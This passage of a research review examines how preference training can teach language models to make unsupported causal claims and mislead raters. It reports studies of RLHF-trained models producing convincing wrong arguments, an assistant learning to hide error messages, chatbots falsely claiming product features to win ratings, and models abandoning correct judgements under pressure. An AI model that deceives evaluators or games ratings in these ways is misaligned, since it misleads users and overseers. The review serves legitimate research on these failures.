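The researchers also read the arguments and the evaluators' comments. The trained model's arguments included more convincing invented evidence, no longer contradicted themselves halfway through, and defended wrong answers with what the researchers call subtle causal fallacies. In their example, about how "hybrid" open-access journals differ from fully open ones, the trained model's argument was that hybrid journals let authors pay for open access and therefore follow one particular type of open access, called "green". The conclusion doesn't follow, but an evaluator found the logic reasonable.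 The untrained model's argument for the same wrong answer contradicted itself, and evaluators noticed.

This observation is weak evidence about unsupported causal claims, because Wen and colleagues did not count how often such fallacies occurred before and after training. The fallacy in the example is also a faulty inference introduced by "since", rather than a correlation mistaken for a cause.

### The re-examination

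Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward model for the reading task did not have access to the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the story.

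The policy also saw too little of the story. The code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens, although the experiment's model, Llama 2, could take in about 4,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. In their own runs of the original code, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time. A policy in that position can't raise its reward by being right more often, only by improving its argument. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs. That may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read programs that misled the evaluators.

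They then repaired the reading experiment in the setting that used the ChatbotArena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50.

A further run helps to separate these changes by using the newer model but leaving out the story text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it had in the original set-up. The small decline in the original must therefore have depended partly on the older model or the style of prompting, and Chandna and colleagues go too far when they attribute it entirely to the missing text.

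According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information, and that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. They still regard the result as an example of unintended misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in that earlier research had other aids for checking an argument, and that the restriction was never mentioned in the original paper. The last point is slightly unfair, because an appendix to that paper lists the reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them. But a reader could easily miss this, and the list does not show that the policy's own text was cut.

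The re-examination did not repeat the human study, so it does not show whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would mislead people more than before. Even if they did, evaluators might approve fewer wrong answers overall. If evaluators approved 46.7 per cent of wrong answers before training and 70.2 per cent after it, as in the original study, then with the repaired model's accuracy, approved wrong answers would fall from about 24 to 20 per cent of all answers. This rough calculation combines two different experiments, but it shows why false positive rates alone can make the effect of training look worse than it is.

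Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training. The original result is best read as evidence about a specific, avoidable situation in which the source of the reward cannot check the answer.

### When the source of the reward cannot see the evidence

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what a model did. They assume that raters form a belief about the parts they can't see and choose whichever option seems better given that belief. Training on these choices then produces the policy that looks best to the raters. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who isn't suspicious enough prefers a log without errors to one that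 shows an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

The clinic's records can play the part of the hidden log. Suppose a rater values a sound causal finding at 1 point, an honest statement that the records can't settle the matter at 0.3, and an unsupported causal claim at −1. One answer cites the 80 treated patients who recovered and concludes that the pill works, and the rater can't open the file. If the rater believes with probability q that the records support this conclusion, the answer is worth

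q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This is more than 0.3 whenever q is above 0.65. A rater who has found the model right about causes seven times out of ten would therefore choose the causal answer even without an illusion of causality. Once the policy has learned to credit the pill whatever the records contain, that success rate no longer holds, but the reward model still reflects it.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it must make raters overestimate it, waste effort on keeping them from underestimating it, or both. The causal answer here is an example of the first. An example of the second is adding pages of calculations to a simple, sound finding to satisfy a suspicious rater. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also covers direct preference optimisation, so removing the reward model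 does not avoid the problem.

A developer who knows exactly what raters see, and what they infer from it, can sometimes correct for the missing information. This correction found the best policy in three of four small simulations, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction cannot recover a difference that raters never see. If the answer leaves out the untreated patients, a rater without the file makes the same choice whether 40 or 80 of them recovered, and no statistical analysis of the choices can distinguish the two cases.

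Raters can also miss evidence that is visible to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched a video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes such raters with a simple equation:

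log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (quality of A − quality of B)

The default covers anything that attracts a rater who hasn't checked the evidence, such as a confident tone. Suppose the cautious answer is better by 2 points and the default favours the causal answer by 0.6. Raters who give the evidence their full attention (a value of 1) choose the causal answer 20 per cent of the time. If the untreated patients are on page nine of a spreadsheet and attention drops to 0.1, they choose it 60 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, training turned the same 60 per cent preference into 94 per cent. Here, that preference comes from raters who would mostly pick the cautious answer if they saw the evidence.

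Collecting more ratings is a poor remedy for this. Xing shows that, even without a default, a developer needs about a hundred times as many ratings to learn which answer is better if raters' attention drops tenfold. The developer also can't tell from the choices whether an even split means that two answers are equally good or that raters missed the difference.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of hidden evidence in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer could see at most the price and had to ask about the rest. A larger language model played the customer and rated the service. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, positive if the purchase had the feature they needed, and −1 if it didn't.

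When the simulated customer rated the conversation straight away, training pushed satisfaction almost to the maximum, while true utility fell to −0.71, far worse than buying nothing. When the customer learned whether the product met the requirement before rating, true utility rose to 0.18. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people knew the facts, satisfaction was 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.71 for the other.

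A second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested such a chatbot by varying the information it had about the feature the customer wanted and counting how often it claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
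| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is the closest measured parallel to an unsupported causal claim, because the chatbot's information did not settle the question. The rise from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent is about what the exponential formula gives for a 60 per cent preference with β at 0.13. The measures used for raters can be applied here by counting claims in the first row as hits and those in the second as false alarms. On this basis, d′ falls from 1.96 to 1.00 and c from −0.17 to −1.51. The chatbot became much readier to make the claim and also worse at limiting it to the right cases. Yet Liang and colleagues found little sign that it had become worse at identifying the facts. They tested this with multiple-choice questions, and the main change was that the chatbot's claims no longer followed its answers.

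These results may not fully carry over to other settings. The claims concerned product features, and the ratings used in training came from a language model. The policies were small by 2026 standards and trained on one narrow task. The second paper also tested models from the first, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence that training has this effect.

Even so, together with the repaired reading experiment, they suggest where unsupported causal claims are most likely to increase. A user may upload a spreadsheet that the rater never sees, or a model may run its own analysis and report only the conclusion. The table shows what training can reward in each case.

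| Who sees the clinic's records | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| Policy, raters and reward model | Claims that fit the records, as far as raters read them correctly |
| Policy and raters | Wording that usually wins, because the reward model can't apply what raters saw |
| Policy only | Claims that sound supported, including those that leave out the untreated patients |
| Nobody | Plausible guesses, because the policy has no way to be right |

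The error can also occur in the first row, since people shown a plain table of a null contingency still tend to see a cause. Better raters or better instructions could change what the policy learns in that row, but in the others the developer first has to restore the missing evidence. A developer can find out which row applies without using any raters, by printing the exact text that the policy, the raters and the reward model received for a few hundred prompts and checking whether it includes the untreated patients.

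## Checking a trained model for unsupported causal claims

A developer can check a finished model's answers without knowing how it was trained. The check can reuse the scenarios that the team wrote for its raters. Each prompt contains the clinic's figures, a sentence about how patients came to take the pill, and a user's question about whether the pill works. Graders then apply the answer key to the model's answer. If a random draw assigned the pill and more of the treated patients recovered, an answer that credits the pill is a hit. If patients chose whether to take the pill, or recovered just as often without it, the same claim is a false alarm.

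Suppose a model credits the pill in 90 per cent of its answers about trials and in 40 per cent of its answers about patients who chose whether to take it. Then d′ is 1.53 and c is −0.51, so the model's answers depend strongly on the kind of evidence, but it credits the pill too often.

A bad result shows that the model makes unsupported causal claims in reply to requests like those in the test, but not that raters taught it to. The evidence in this area therefore bears on the policy link, and only on the policy's behaviour after training. No published study appears to have run this exact test on answers that models wrote freely.

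### How the request changes the answer

The most relevant results come from Okumura, who tested four leading models of May 2026 on six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. Each scenario described a correlation that could not establish a cause. In one, consultants wrote reports 40 per cent faster after their firm introduced AI tools, but the firm may have improved its procedures at the same time. An academic version of each scenario asked whether the data showed that AI caused the effect, and an advisory version asked for help with a management decision. Each model answered every version ten times, for a total of 480 responses. An answer counted as cautious if it gave a specific reason to doubt the causal claim, which meant a score of at least 2 on the caution scale.

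In a second experiment, the models gave new answers to the advisory requests, and Okumura replied to each with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Cautious, academic request | Cautious, advisory request | Cautious after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
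| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

These models could evidently raise the right objections, since they did so almost every time someone asked about causes. Okumura concludes that advisory requests suppress caution because the models put helpfulness first, but the prompts do not isolate that effect. In the main text, Okumura describes the statistical content of the two versions as identical, but the appendix shows that five of the six advisory prompts omit the figures. In one, the user says only that the company would like to adopt AI agents and asks where to start. Okumura omitted the figures so that only the framing would change, but this also changed the information given to the models.

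Only one advisory prompt, the one about the consultants, states its figure, and it produced 34 of the 35 cautious advisory answers. Three of the models answered it cautiously all ten times, and Gemini did so four times. The other five prompts produced one cautious answer in 200. After seeing the results, Okumura reclassified the consultants' prompt as a different type of request because it asks "How should we judge this?" and does not assume that the company will go ahead. The type of request may explain the difference, but so may the stated figure, and one prompt of this type is not enough to tell which.

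A response can also score low without making an unsupported causal claim. Someone who asks where to start with AI agents may get a list of first steps that mentions no data and asserts no effect. The list would score 0 or 1 without misreading any evidence. It does assume that the agents will help, which a good consultant would probably question. But the result is better evidence that models don't volunteer doubts than that they misread data.

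The other limitations matter less. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every response, including its own, and the human check covered only Opus 4.7's advisory answers. A limit of 1,000 tokens could have cut off reservations at the end of a long plan, but the appendix lists this limit only for the two Claude models, and caution fell just as far in the other two. All prompts were in Japanese and about one subject. Each model answered six advisory prompts ten times, and repeated answers to one prompt provide little evidence about other prompts, so the 240 advisory responses are closer to six observations per model than to 60.

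The recovery after one sentence is hard to interpret, because a model that becomes cautious when asked to reconsider may be correcting a mistake or just giving way. The sentence names causal relationships, so the model can infer what kind of objection the user wants, and the test did not compare it with a neutral request to think again. The test also included no scenario in which a causal claim was sound. Geng and colleagues found that models often give up correct causal judgements under pressure. Across 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7 to 27.3 per cent, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8 to 84.5 per cent.

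A better version would state the figures in every prompt and separately vary whether the user asks for a verdict or a plan and whether the data come from a sound trial. If models are less cautious about weak data when the user asks for a plan, the request for a plan is the cause. If asking models to reconsider also makes them doubt the sound trial, it has changed their response bias and is a poor remedy.

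### Earlier tests of headlines and patient records

María Victoria Carro and her colleagues tested the illusion of causality more directly in three papers, but on models that developers have long since replaced: GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the first paper, they took 100 absurd correlations from a website that collects them, gave the models an abstract about each one, and asked them to write headlines in the role of a journalist. GPT-4o-Mini wrote a causal headline for 35 per cent of the abstracts and Gemini for 34 per cent. Claude did so less often.

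The researchers then changed the prompt so that the journalist mistakenly believed the abstract had found a cause. All three models wrote more causal headlines. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, at 17 per cent, though the researchers do not specify whether this means percentage points. Even with the changed prompt, Claude wrote fewer causal headlines than the other two models had with the original one.

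*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, larger version of the test, with 1,000 abstracts. Headlines were causal in 35.4 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-Mini, 28.9 per cent for Gemini and 17.5 per cent for Claude. When the models played a senior researcher announcing their own findings, the shares were 30.1, 30.9 and 12.9 per cent. Some abstracts stated that correlation does not imply causation, but this hardly helped. For example, 85.7 per cent of Claude's headlines for those abstracts were correlational, compared with 84.1 per cent for abstracts with no cue either way.

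Both papers compare these shares with the 22 per cent of human-written press releases that Yu and colleagues found to be exaggerated. This is not a proper human baseline, because the press releases were about real health research, in which a causal link is often plausible, whereas the models wrote about topics such as an internet meme and wind power in Fiji. Carro and colleagues also counted headlines with "may" or "might" as causal, while Yu and colleagues counted only direct causal claims. A fair comparison would have people write headlines for the same abstracts.

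The 2024 paper also adapted the patient-records task. The models read 1,000 lists, each with 20 to 100 patients and a null contingency, and rated the treatment from 0 to 100. The table gives one run at each model's default settings.

| Model | Average rating | Answered exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.2 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% |

The third paper, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), has the same main title and reports the same averages for the default settings, so it is not an independent replication. It adds ten repetitions of every scenario, which produced nearly the same averages. It also reports that invented treatments such as "Glimber" received ratings at least as high as real ones, so knowledge that a drug such as paracetamol works cannot explain the high ratings.

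The rating scale can explain part of these results because it starts at zero, as scales do in many experiments with people. A model that avoids extreme numbers, a possibility the researchers raise, would therefore appear to infer a cause. The prompt also defined 50 as "quite effective" and told the models to reply only with a number, so they could not answer that the records were inconclusive. Claude's median rating of 50 could mean that it judged the treatment quite effective or that it tends to choose the middle of a scale.

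Some uncertainty would also have been reasonable. In the one example that the 2025 paper prints in full, half of each group recovered (13 of 26 treated patients and 3 of 6 untreated patients). With so few untreated patients, the true difference could be up to about 44 percentage points in either direction. (The summary printed with the example gives recovery rates of 80 per cent, which do not match the list.) This uncertainty does not justify GPT-4o-Mini's average of 75, because the data are as consistent with harm as with benefit.

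No human participants judged the lists given to the models. The models' instructions followed the experiment by Moreno-Fernández and colleagues, whose participants gave Batatrim an average rating of 43, close to Claude's average. But those participants saw patients one at a time and could not take notes, while the models received the whole list at once. The test of the models also included no effective treatments, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o-Mini would have rated an effective drug higher than a useless one.

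A final task in the 2024 paper concerned superstitions. The models read testimonies, such as ones in which bad luck came before a mirror was broken, and rated how likely the outcome was given the cause. GPT-4o-Mini's average was 57, Claude's 27 and Gemini's 14. These ratings are weak evidence of an illusion because the models rated likelihood rather than causation. Bad luck also happens to people who break no mirrors, so the right answer need not be 0.

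### Tests of newer models

It is not clear that newer models avoid the error. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 100 people on each task, providing the human baseline that the earlier work lacked. In the task closest to causal claims, people and nine models read two ambiguous stories, one about a surge of emails and a promotion, the other about a visit by some owners and a rise in prices. They rated how connected the events were on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "uncertain".

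People's average rating was 4.34. GPT-5 averaged 5.54 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, while a small DeepSeek model averaged 4.14, slightly below people. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but their average was still 11 per cent above people's.

Mai and colleagues also varied the evidence for four of the models. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 6.98 when records directly confirmed one. The model clearly responded to evidence, but it rated the ambiguous stories more than four fifths of the way from 2.55 to 6.98. That looks more like a readiness to accept causes than an inability to tell good evidence from bad. However, two stories give only weak support for a general conclusion, and suspicion may be a sensible reaction to stories written to sound suspicious.

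In the paper's two other tasks, models had to choose between two groups or two companies with the same proportion of favourable reports but different numbers of reports. Most models preferred the one with more reports. This preference is not a causal error, because a larger sample with the same proportion gives more assurance, and choosing it is a reasonable way to break a tie.

Models show a similar lean toward accepting medical claims. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 17 hypotheses that four clinicians had assessed. Most models accepted all 11 valid hypotheses, but every model also accepted at least three of the six invalid ones, and some accepted five. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the model that it was a researcher "trying to provide evidence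 for the hypothesis".

*NIBench* (2026) tests the most recent models, having AI agents analyse brain-imaging data and judge whether the data support a claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 made 18 judgements that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious. Across three questions, access to the data raised Claude's accuracy from 59.3 to 73.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's from 40.7 to 73.1 per cent. But on one question, the data changed Claude's usual verdict from wrong to right for one claim and from right to wrong for three. Not all the claims were about causes, and nobody seems to have given models of this generation the patient-records task.

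### Why raters may not be responsible

All of these tests examine a model after training, so any stage of training could have produced the results. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is an obvious candidate. People write that coffee boosts memory or that a policy cut crime far more often than they explain why the data can't support such claims, and a model that imitates them will do the same.

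Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested how much pretraining matters for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and framing effects. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own set of example instructions and answers, and trained both models on each set. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

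However, the grouping was loose. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by examples scored 0.03. The examples could also change a bias a lot. After instruction training, one measure of belief bias (the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) went from about zero to 0.50 in T5 and to −0.32 in OLMo. Itzhak and colleagues did not test preference-based training.

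*SoundnessBench* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3.5 on 327 research proposals. The version without instruction training recognised 19.0 per cent of the weak proposals and the trained version 19.2 per cent, while both recognised more than 92 per cent of the strong ones. This model's tendency to rate weak proposals too favourably therefore existed before instruction training. Raters may still have influenced the pretrained model indirectly, because its training text may include answers that earlier chatbots wrote.

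The request could also lead a model to make unsupported causal claims. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing prior beliefs analysed the same data to answer the same question and often reached opposite conclusions. The researchers had assigned the beliefs in the prompt, so training cannot explain why the agents differed, though it could explain why they followed the prompt so readily.

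Comparing the same model at successive stages of training would help, but existing comparisons measure behaviour other than unsupported causal claims, and their results conflict. Sycophancy is the best studied of these behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that models already show most of their sycophancy after instruction training, but *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that the effect of a user's stated opinion on a version of OLMo 3.1 rose from 19 to 42 points during preference training.

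Even if unsupported causal claims increase during preference training, the increase may not come from human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled at that stage. But half of the 250,000 preference pairs it describes treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's without any judging, and a GPT model judged the other half. Training only on the unjudged pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the judged ones. So a model can become more agreeable during preference training even when no human or AI rater chose the agreeable answers.

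Training after the preference stage can also add to the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors through the training of Tülu 3, an open model. The error rate rose at every stage and reached 3.83 per cent after the last, which rewards answers that a program can verify and uses no preferences. That was 37 per cent higher than the rate after preference training. Shapira and colleagues write that most evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation method.

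### The comparison that would decide

To find out whether raters are responsible, a team would have to intervene in the training. It would start with a model that has been through pretraining and instruction training, and measure its hits and false alarms on the clinic scenarios. It would then make several copies and give each the same preference training, with the same prompts and pairs of answers. The labels would vary between copies only for pairs whose answers differ on whether the data support a causal claim.

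One copy of the model trains on the labels that raters chose. A second trains on labels from the answer key, which favour the causal answer when a sound trial supports it and the cautious answer when the evidence is weak. The third trains on the same text with labels set by coin toss, so it learns no consistent preference between the two kinds of claim.

The coin-toss copy is necessary because correct labels could reduce false alarms whatever caused them. Suppose the model made unsupported claims 40 per cent of the time both before and after training on raters' labels, but 15 per cent of the time after training on the key. Training on the key would be a good remedy, but the raters would not have caused the problem. The expected share of false alarms differs depending on the cause.

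| Main cause | Stages of training | Raters' labels compared with coin-toss labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | High from the start, with little change later | About the same |
| Instruction examples | Rises with instruction training, then changes little | About the same |
| The request | High for some requests and low for others at every stage | About the same |
| Preference training in general, for instance a learned liking for confident wording | Rises with preference training | Both rise equally |
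| Raters' judgements of causal claims | Rises with preference training | Higher with raters' labels |

In an invented example, the starting model makes unsupported claims in 20 per cent of cases. The share is 45 per cent after training on raters' labels, 28 per cent with coin-toss labels and 12 per cent with the key. The raters' judgements of causal claims would then account for 17 points of the 25-point rise, and the rest of the preference training for the other 8. The drop to 12 per cent would confirm that these labels can change the model's behaviour. Without that drop, finding no difference between the copies trained on raters' labels and coin-toss labels could just mean that the data contained too few causal pairs.

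More than one explanation can be true at once. Preference training has little effect on a habit that the starting model rarely shows, so raters would worsen the habit mainly in a model that had already learned it from pretraining text. It would then be pointless to ask whether the raters or the pretraining text was the real cause.

Researchers could train another copy of the model on labels from raters who were asked which answer the data support, instead of which is better. If this copy makes far fewer false alarms than the copy trained on ordinary labels, raters can recognise an unsupported claim but reward it anyway.

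The team should repeat each training run, because chance affects the result. Itzhak and colleagues found that biases varied somewhat more between repeated runs than scores on a knowledge test did. If repeated runs differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, two single runs could differ by about 11 points by chance alone. Averaging five runs of each kind would reduce that difference to about 5 points.

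Pretrained models need a different test because they continue text and may not answer a request. The team can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the causal and correlational answers after the same data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to 13 versions of five models. It scores each question in 81 forms, once on its own and 80 times with a prompt that names either the right answer or a wrong one. Testing many forms reduces the risk of mistaking a change in how a model handles one kind of prompt for a change in its judgement.

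Outside researchers could run the whole comparison on OLMo 3 or Tülu 3, whose developers publish the model after each stage of training. They would have to collect human labels themselves, because much of OLMo 3's preference data comes from other models. The result might not hold for commercial models, since *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that recent leading models resisted a user who ended a question with "right?", while none of the open models did at any stage of training. Only the companies that train the commercial models have the earlier versions needed to run the comparison on them.

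## Reducing the error in ratings and in training

A team can try to reduce unsupported causal claims by changing what raters do, repairing the reward model, or training the policy on questions whose answers are known. Psychologists have tested ways to reduce the illusion of causality, but in people who rated drugs rather than AI answers. AI researchers have tested their remedies mostly on length, hedging and factual errors. None of the studies below counted unsupported causal claims in a model's answers, so a team would have to check each remedy with its own scenarios.

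### Teaching people to look at the untreated patients

The best-tested remedy for people is a workshop in which they first make the error themselves. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of it with teenagers at a technology summer camp. The instructors attached a piece of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and said that it improved body and mind. Students solved mazes while wearing it, with nothing to compare their results to. They then did physical exercises without it and again with it, so practice could explain any improvement. Afterwards, the instructors explained why a high recovery rate among people who take a remedy does not by itself show that the remedy works, and why a fertiliser test should not compare a rainy farm with a dry one.

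The session took about 80 minutes. The students also did the patient-records task, where they chose which of 40 patients received a drug. Of the 60 students analysed, 31 did the task after the workshop and 29 before it. Each student judged two drugs. One was useless, as 75 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it, and the other raised recovery from 12.5 to 75 per cent.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Useless drug | Effective drug |
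|---|---|---|
| Before the workshop | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| After the workshop | 30.6 | 71.8 |

The gap between the two ratings grew from about 9 points to 41, so the students got better at telling the two drugs apart. If the workshop had only made them suspicious, they would probably have marked down the effective drug too. But that drug's effect was so large that even a very sceptical student could accept it. A drug that raised recovery from 55 to 75 per cent would have been a harder test of whether the students had become too cautious.

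In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) held a similar workshop in Spanish schools, using a metal ring instead of the ferrite. They piloted it with 287 students, then ran it with 1,668 students in 40 schools. Hired instructors taught the workshop, and the control classes attended an astronomy session before the test. Ninety per cent of the students who tried the ring believed it worked at least a little.

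The paper reports an effect of 0.48 on ratings of the useless drug. The published test statistics show that this is a rank correlation, although the paper labels it d, which usually means a difference in standard deviations. If one student were picked at random from each group, the control student would have given the useless drug the higher rating about 74 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. For the effective drug, the figure was within 1 point of 50 per cent. The study assigned whole classes but analysed students individually, which overstates its precision, though an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance in which classes got the workshop.

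Six months later, 353 students from ten of the schools judged injections that might make hostile aliens harmless, a story unlike anything in the workshop. Of these, 257 had taken the workshop and 96 had not. The workshop's effect on ratings of the useless injection was 0.27, a little over half its original size, and ratings of the effective injection again did not differ reliably between the two groups. A company that trained its raters this way should probably repeat the lesson at least twice a year.

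The lesson is less certain to help someone who reads a finished table, because in all of these tasks students chose whom to treat. Those who had taken the workshop treated fewer patients and so saw more untreated ones. In the large study, about 70 per cent of the workshop's effect on ratings remained after the researchers allowed for this difference. Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018), in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, found that none of the effect remained. They compared 47 psychology students, who had been taught about vague personality descriptions that seem to fit everyone and about people's habit of testing only examples that suit their theory, with 59 students who took the test before the lesson.

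The trained students rated a useless drug 0.65 standard deviations lower, but apparently only because they had given it to fewer patients. Raters cannot choose which patients to observe, so this lesson might not help them. The test also included no effective drug, so the result could reflect general scepticism.

In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) asked whether such lessons work by motivating people or by informing them. They ran three online experiments with about 200 people each. Participants earned £1, and some were offered a bonus of up to £2, which shrank by 2 pence for every point by which their rating of a useless drug missed the correct answer. The bonus made no detectable difference. The data favoured "no effect" by about six to one when people heard of the bonus just before rating the drug, and by about five to one when they heard of it before seeing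 any patients.

In the third experiment, some participants read that people often misjudge causes and that they should compare recovery with and without the treatment. Their ratings were lower, although the difference was clear only among people who had been told the budget for the drug was generous. Again, the ratings seemed to fall entirely because participants treated fewer patients. The instructions also changed the goal from healing patients to finding out whether the drug worked, so the information may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the results suggest that paying raters for accuracy will achieve little if they do not know which comparison to make.

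Statistical adjustment cannot show how much of these lessons would carry over to raters, because the experimenters did not control how many patients each person treated. A team could find out by training half of its raters and then giving all of them the same fixed tables, including some from sound trials with modest effects. The team should also include data from patients who chose their own treatment, because the workshops taught students about confounders but the experimenters never tested whether the students could spot one.

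### Changing what raters see and answer

Changing the task may be cheaper than training people, and its effect does not wear off. The change with the most direct support is showing raters the comparison group. In the experiment by Barreiro and colleagues, people gave a useless substance lower ratings when they saw the two recovery rates side by side in a tree diagram than when they saw an ordinary table, although the average rating was still far from zero with the tree. The participants did not choose between AI answers, so the benefit for raters is an extrapolation.

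One proposed remedy is to show raters the study design above the two answers, for instance "patients decided for themselves whether to take the pill". This label gives raters a fact about the specific data, unlike the general warning about correlation, which failed to help readers separate good claims from bad ones. The label should appear on every item, including sound trials, because raters may otherwise learn that its presence means "reject the causal answer".

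Asking raters separately which answer the data support is also a proposal, and its value depends on why raters err. In the earlier invented example, 65 per cent of raters chose an unsupported claim when asked which answer was better, but only 30 per cent did when asked which answer the data supported. Suppose the starting model makes the claim 20 per cent of the time and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.5. Training on the answers to the general question would raise the share to about 46 per cent, while training on the answers about support would lower it to about 4 per cent. If raters cannot recognise an unsupported claim, however, they will make the same mistake on both questions.

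The developer also has to decide how to combine the two judgements. If it averages them, an answer's charm can make up for a false inference. It would be safer to use the general rating only to choose between answers already judged to be supported by the data.

Trained specialists could answer the support question for prompts that contain data, without replacing all the ordinary raters. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of ordinary raters and 20 per cent of specialists prefer the unsupported claim. Most ratings would then favour the supported claim once specialists supplied more than a quarter of them. A team should measure how often its own specialists prefer unsupported claims before paying for them. In the work by Haber and colleagues, trained reviewers often disagreed about real health studies, so specialists are likely to be more useful for clear cases, such as a missing comparison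 group, than for contested research designs.

A written critique could point out what an answer omits: "The answer cites 80 treated patients who recovered. The second row shows that 80 of 100 untreated patients recovered too." The closest evidence comes from Palta and colleagues, who found that showing people arguments for and against an answer together did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But those arguments contained no new facts, whereas a rater can check this critique against the table in seconds. Sound causal claims would need critiques too, and some should report that the critic found no fault, because raters who see only objections may learn to reject whatever is criticised.

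### Repairing the reward model

Better ratings will not remove a preference for causal wording that the reward model learned from other data. The most direct fix would be to add training pairs like those used to test the raters, in which only the evidence changes. The labels would favour the causal answer when the evidence comes from a trial, and the correlational answer when patients chose their own treatment.

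The arithmetic shows why this should work. Let w be the part of the causal answer's lead that comes from its wording, and e the part that comes from the evidence. The lead is w + e for the trial and w − e for the patients who chose, so w is the response bias and 2e is the discrimination. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the reward model assigns to both correct labels together is

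P(both labels) = 1/(1 + exp(−(e + w))) × 1/(1 + exp(−(e − w)))

For any value of e, this probability is highest when w is 0. A reward model that copies the raters who chose the causal answer in 75 and 65 per cent of pairs has w at 0.86 and e at 0.24, which puts the probability at 26 per cent. Setting w to 0, which removes the liking for causal wording, raises it to 31 per cent. Reaching 78 per cent also requires the model to make real use of the evidence, with e at 2.

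A reward model could therefore improve at first just by losing any preference between causal and non-causal explanations, without learning anything about study design. It could also learn to react to the phrase "random draw", so the training pairs need the same control sentences and varied wording as the audit. The team should then test the model on designs and topics absent from the training data.

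For causal claims, this repair is still a proposal. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, further training on pairs of answers with controlled changes in traits such as length and confidence. The training raised five reward models' average accuracy on a hard benchmark from 52.5 to 54.5 per cent, though one of the five got slightly worse. Those pairs changed the style of an answer, so the result is weak evidence of how well training would work with pairs that keep the style and change the evidence.

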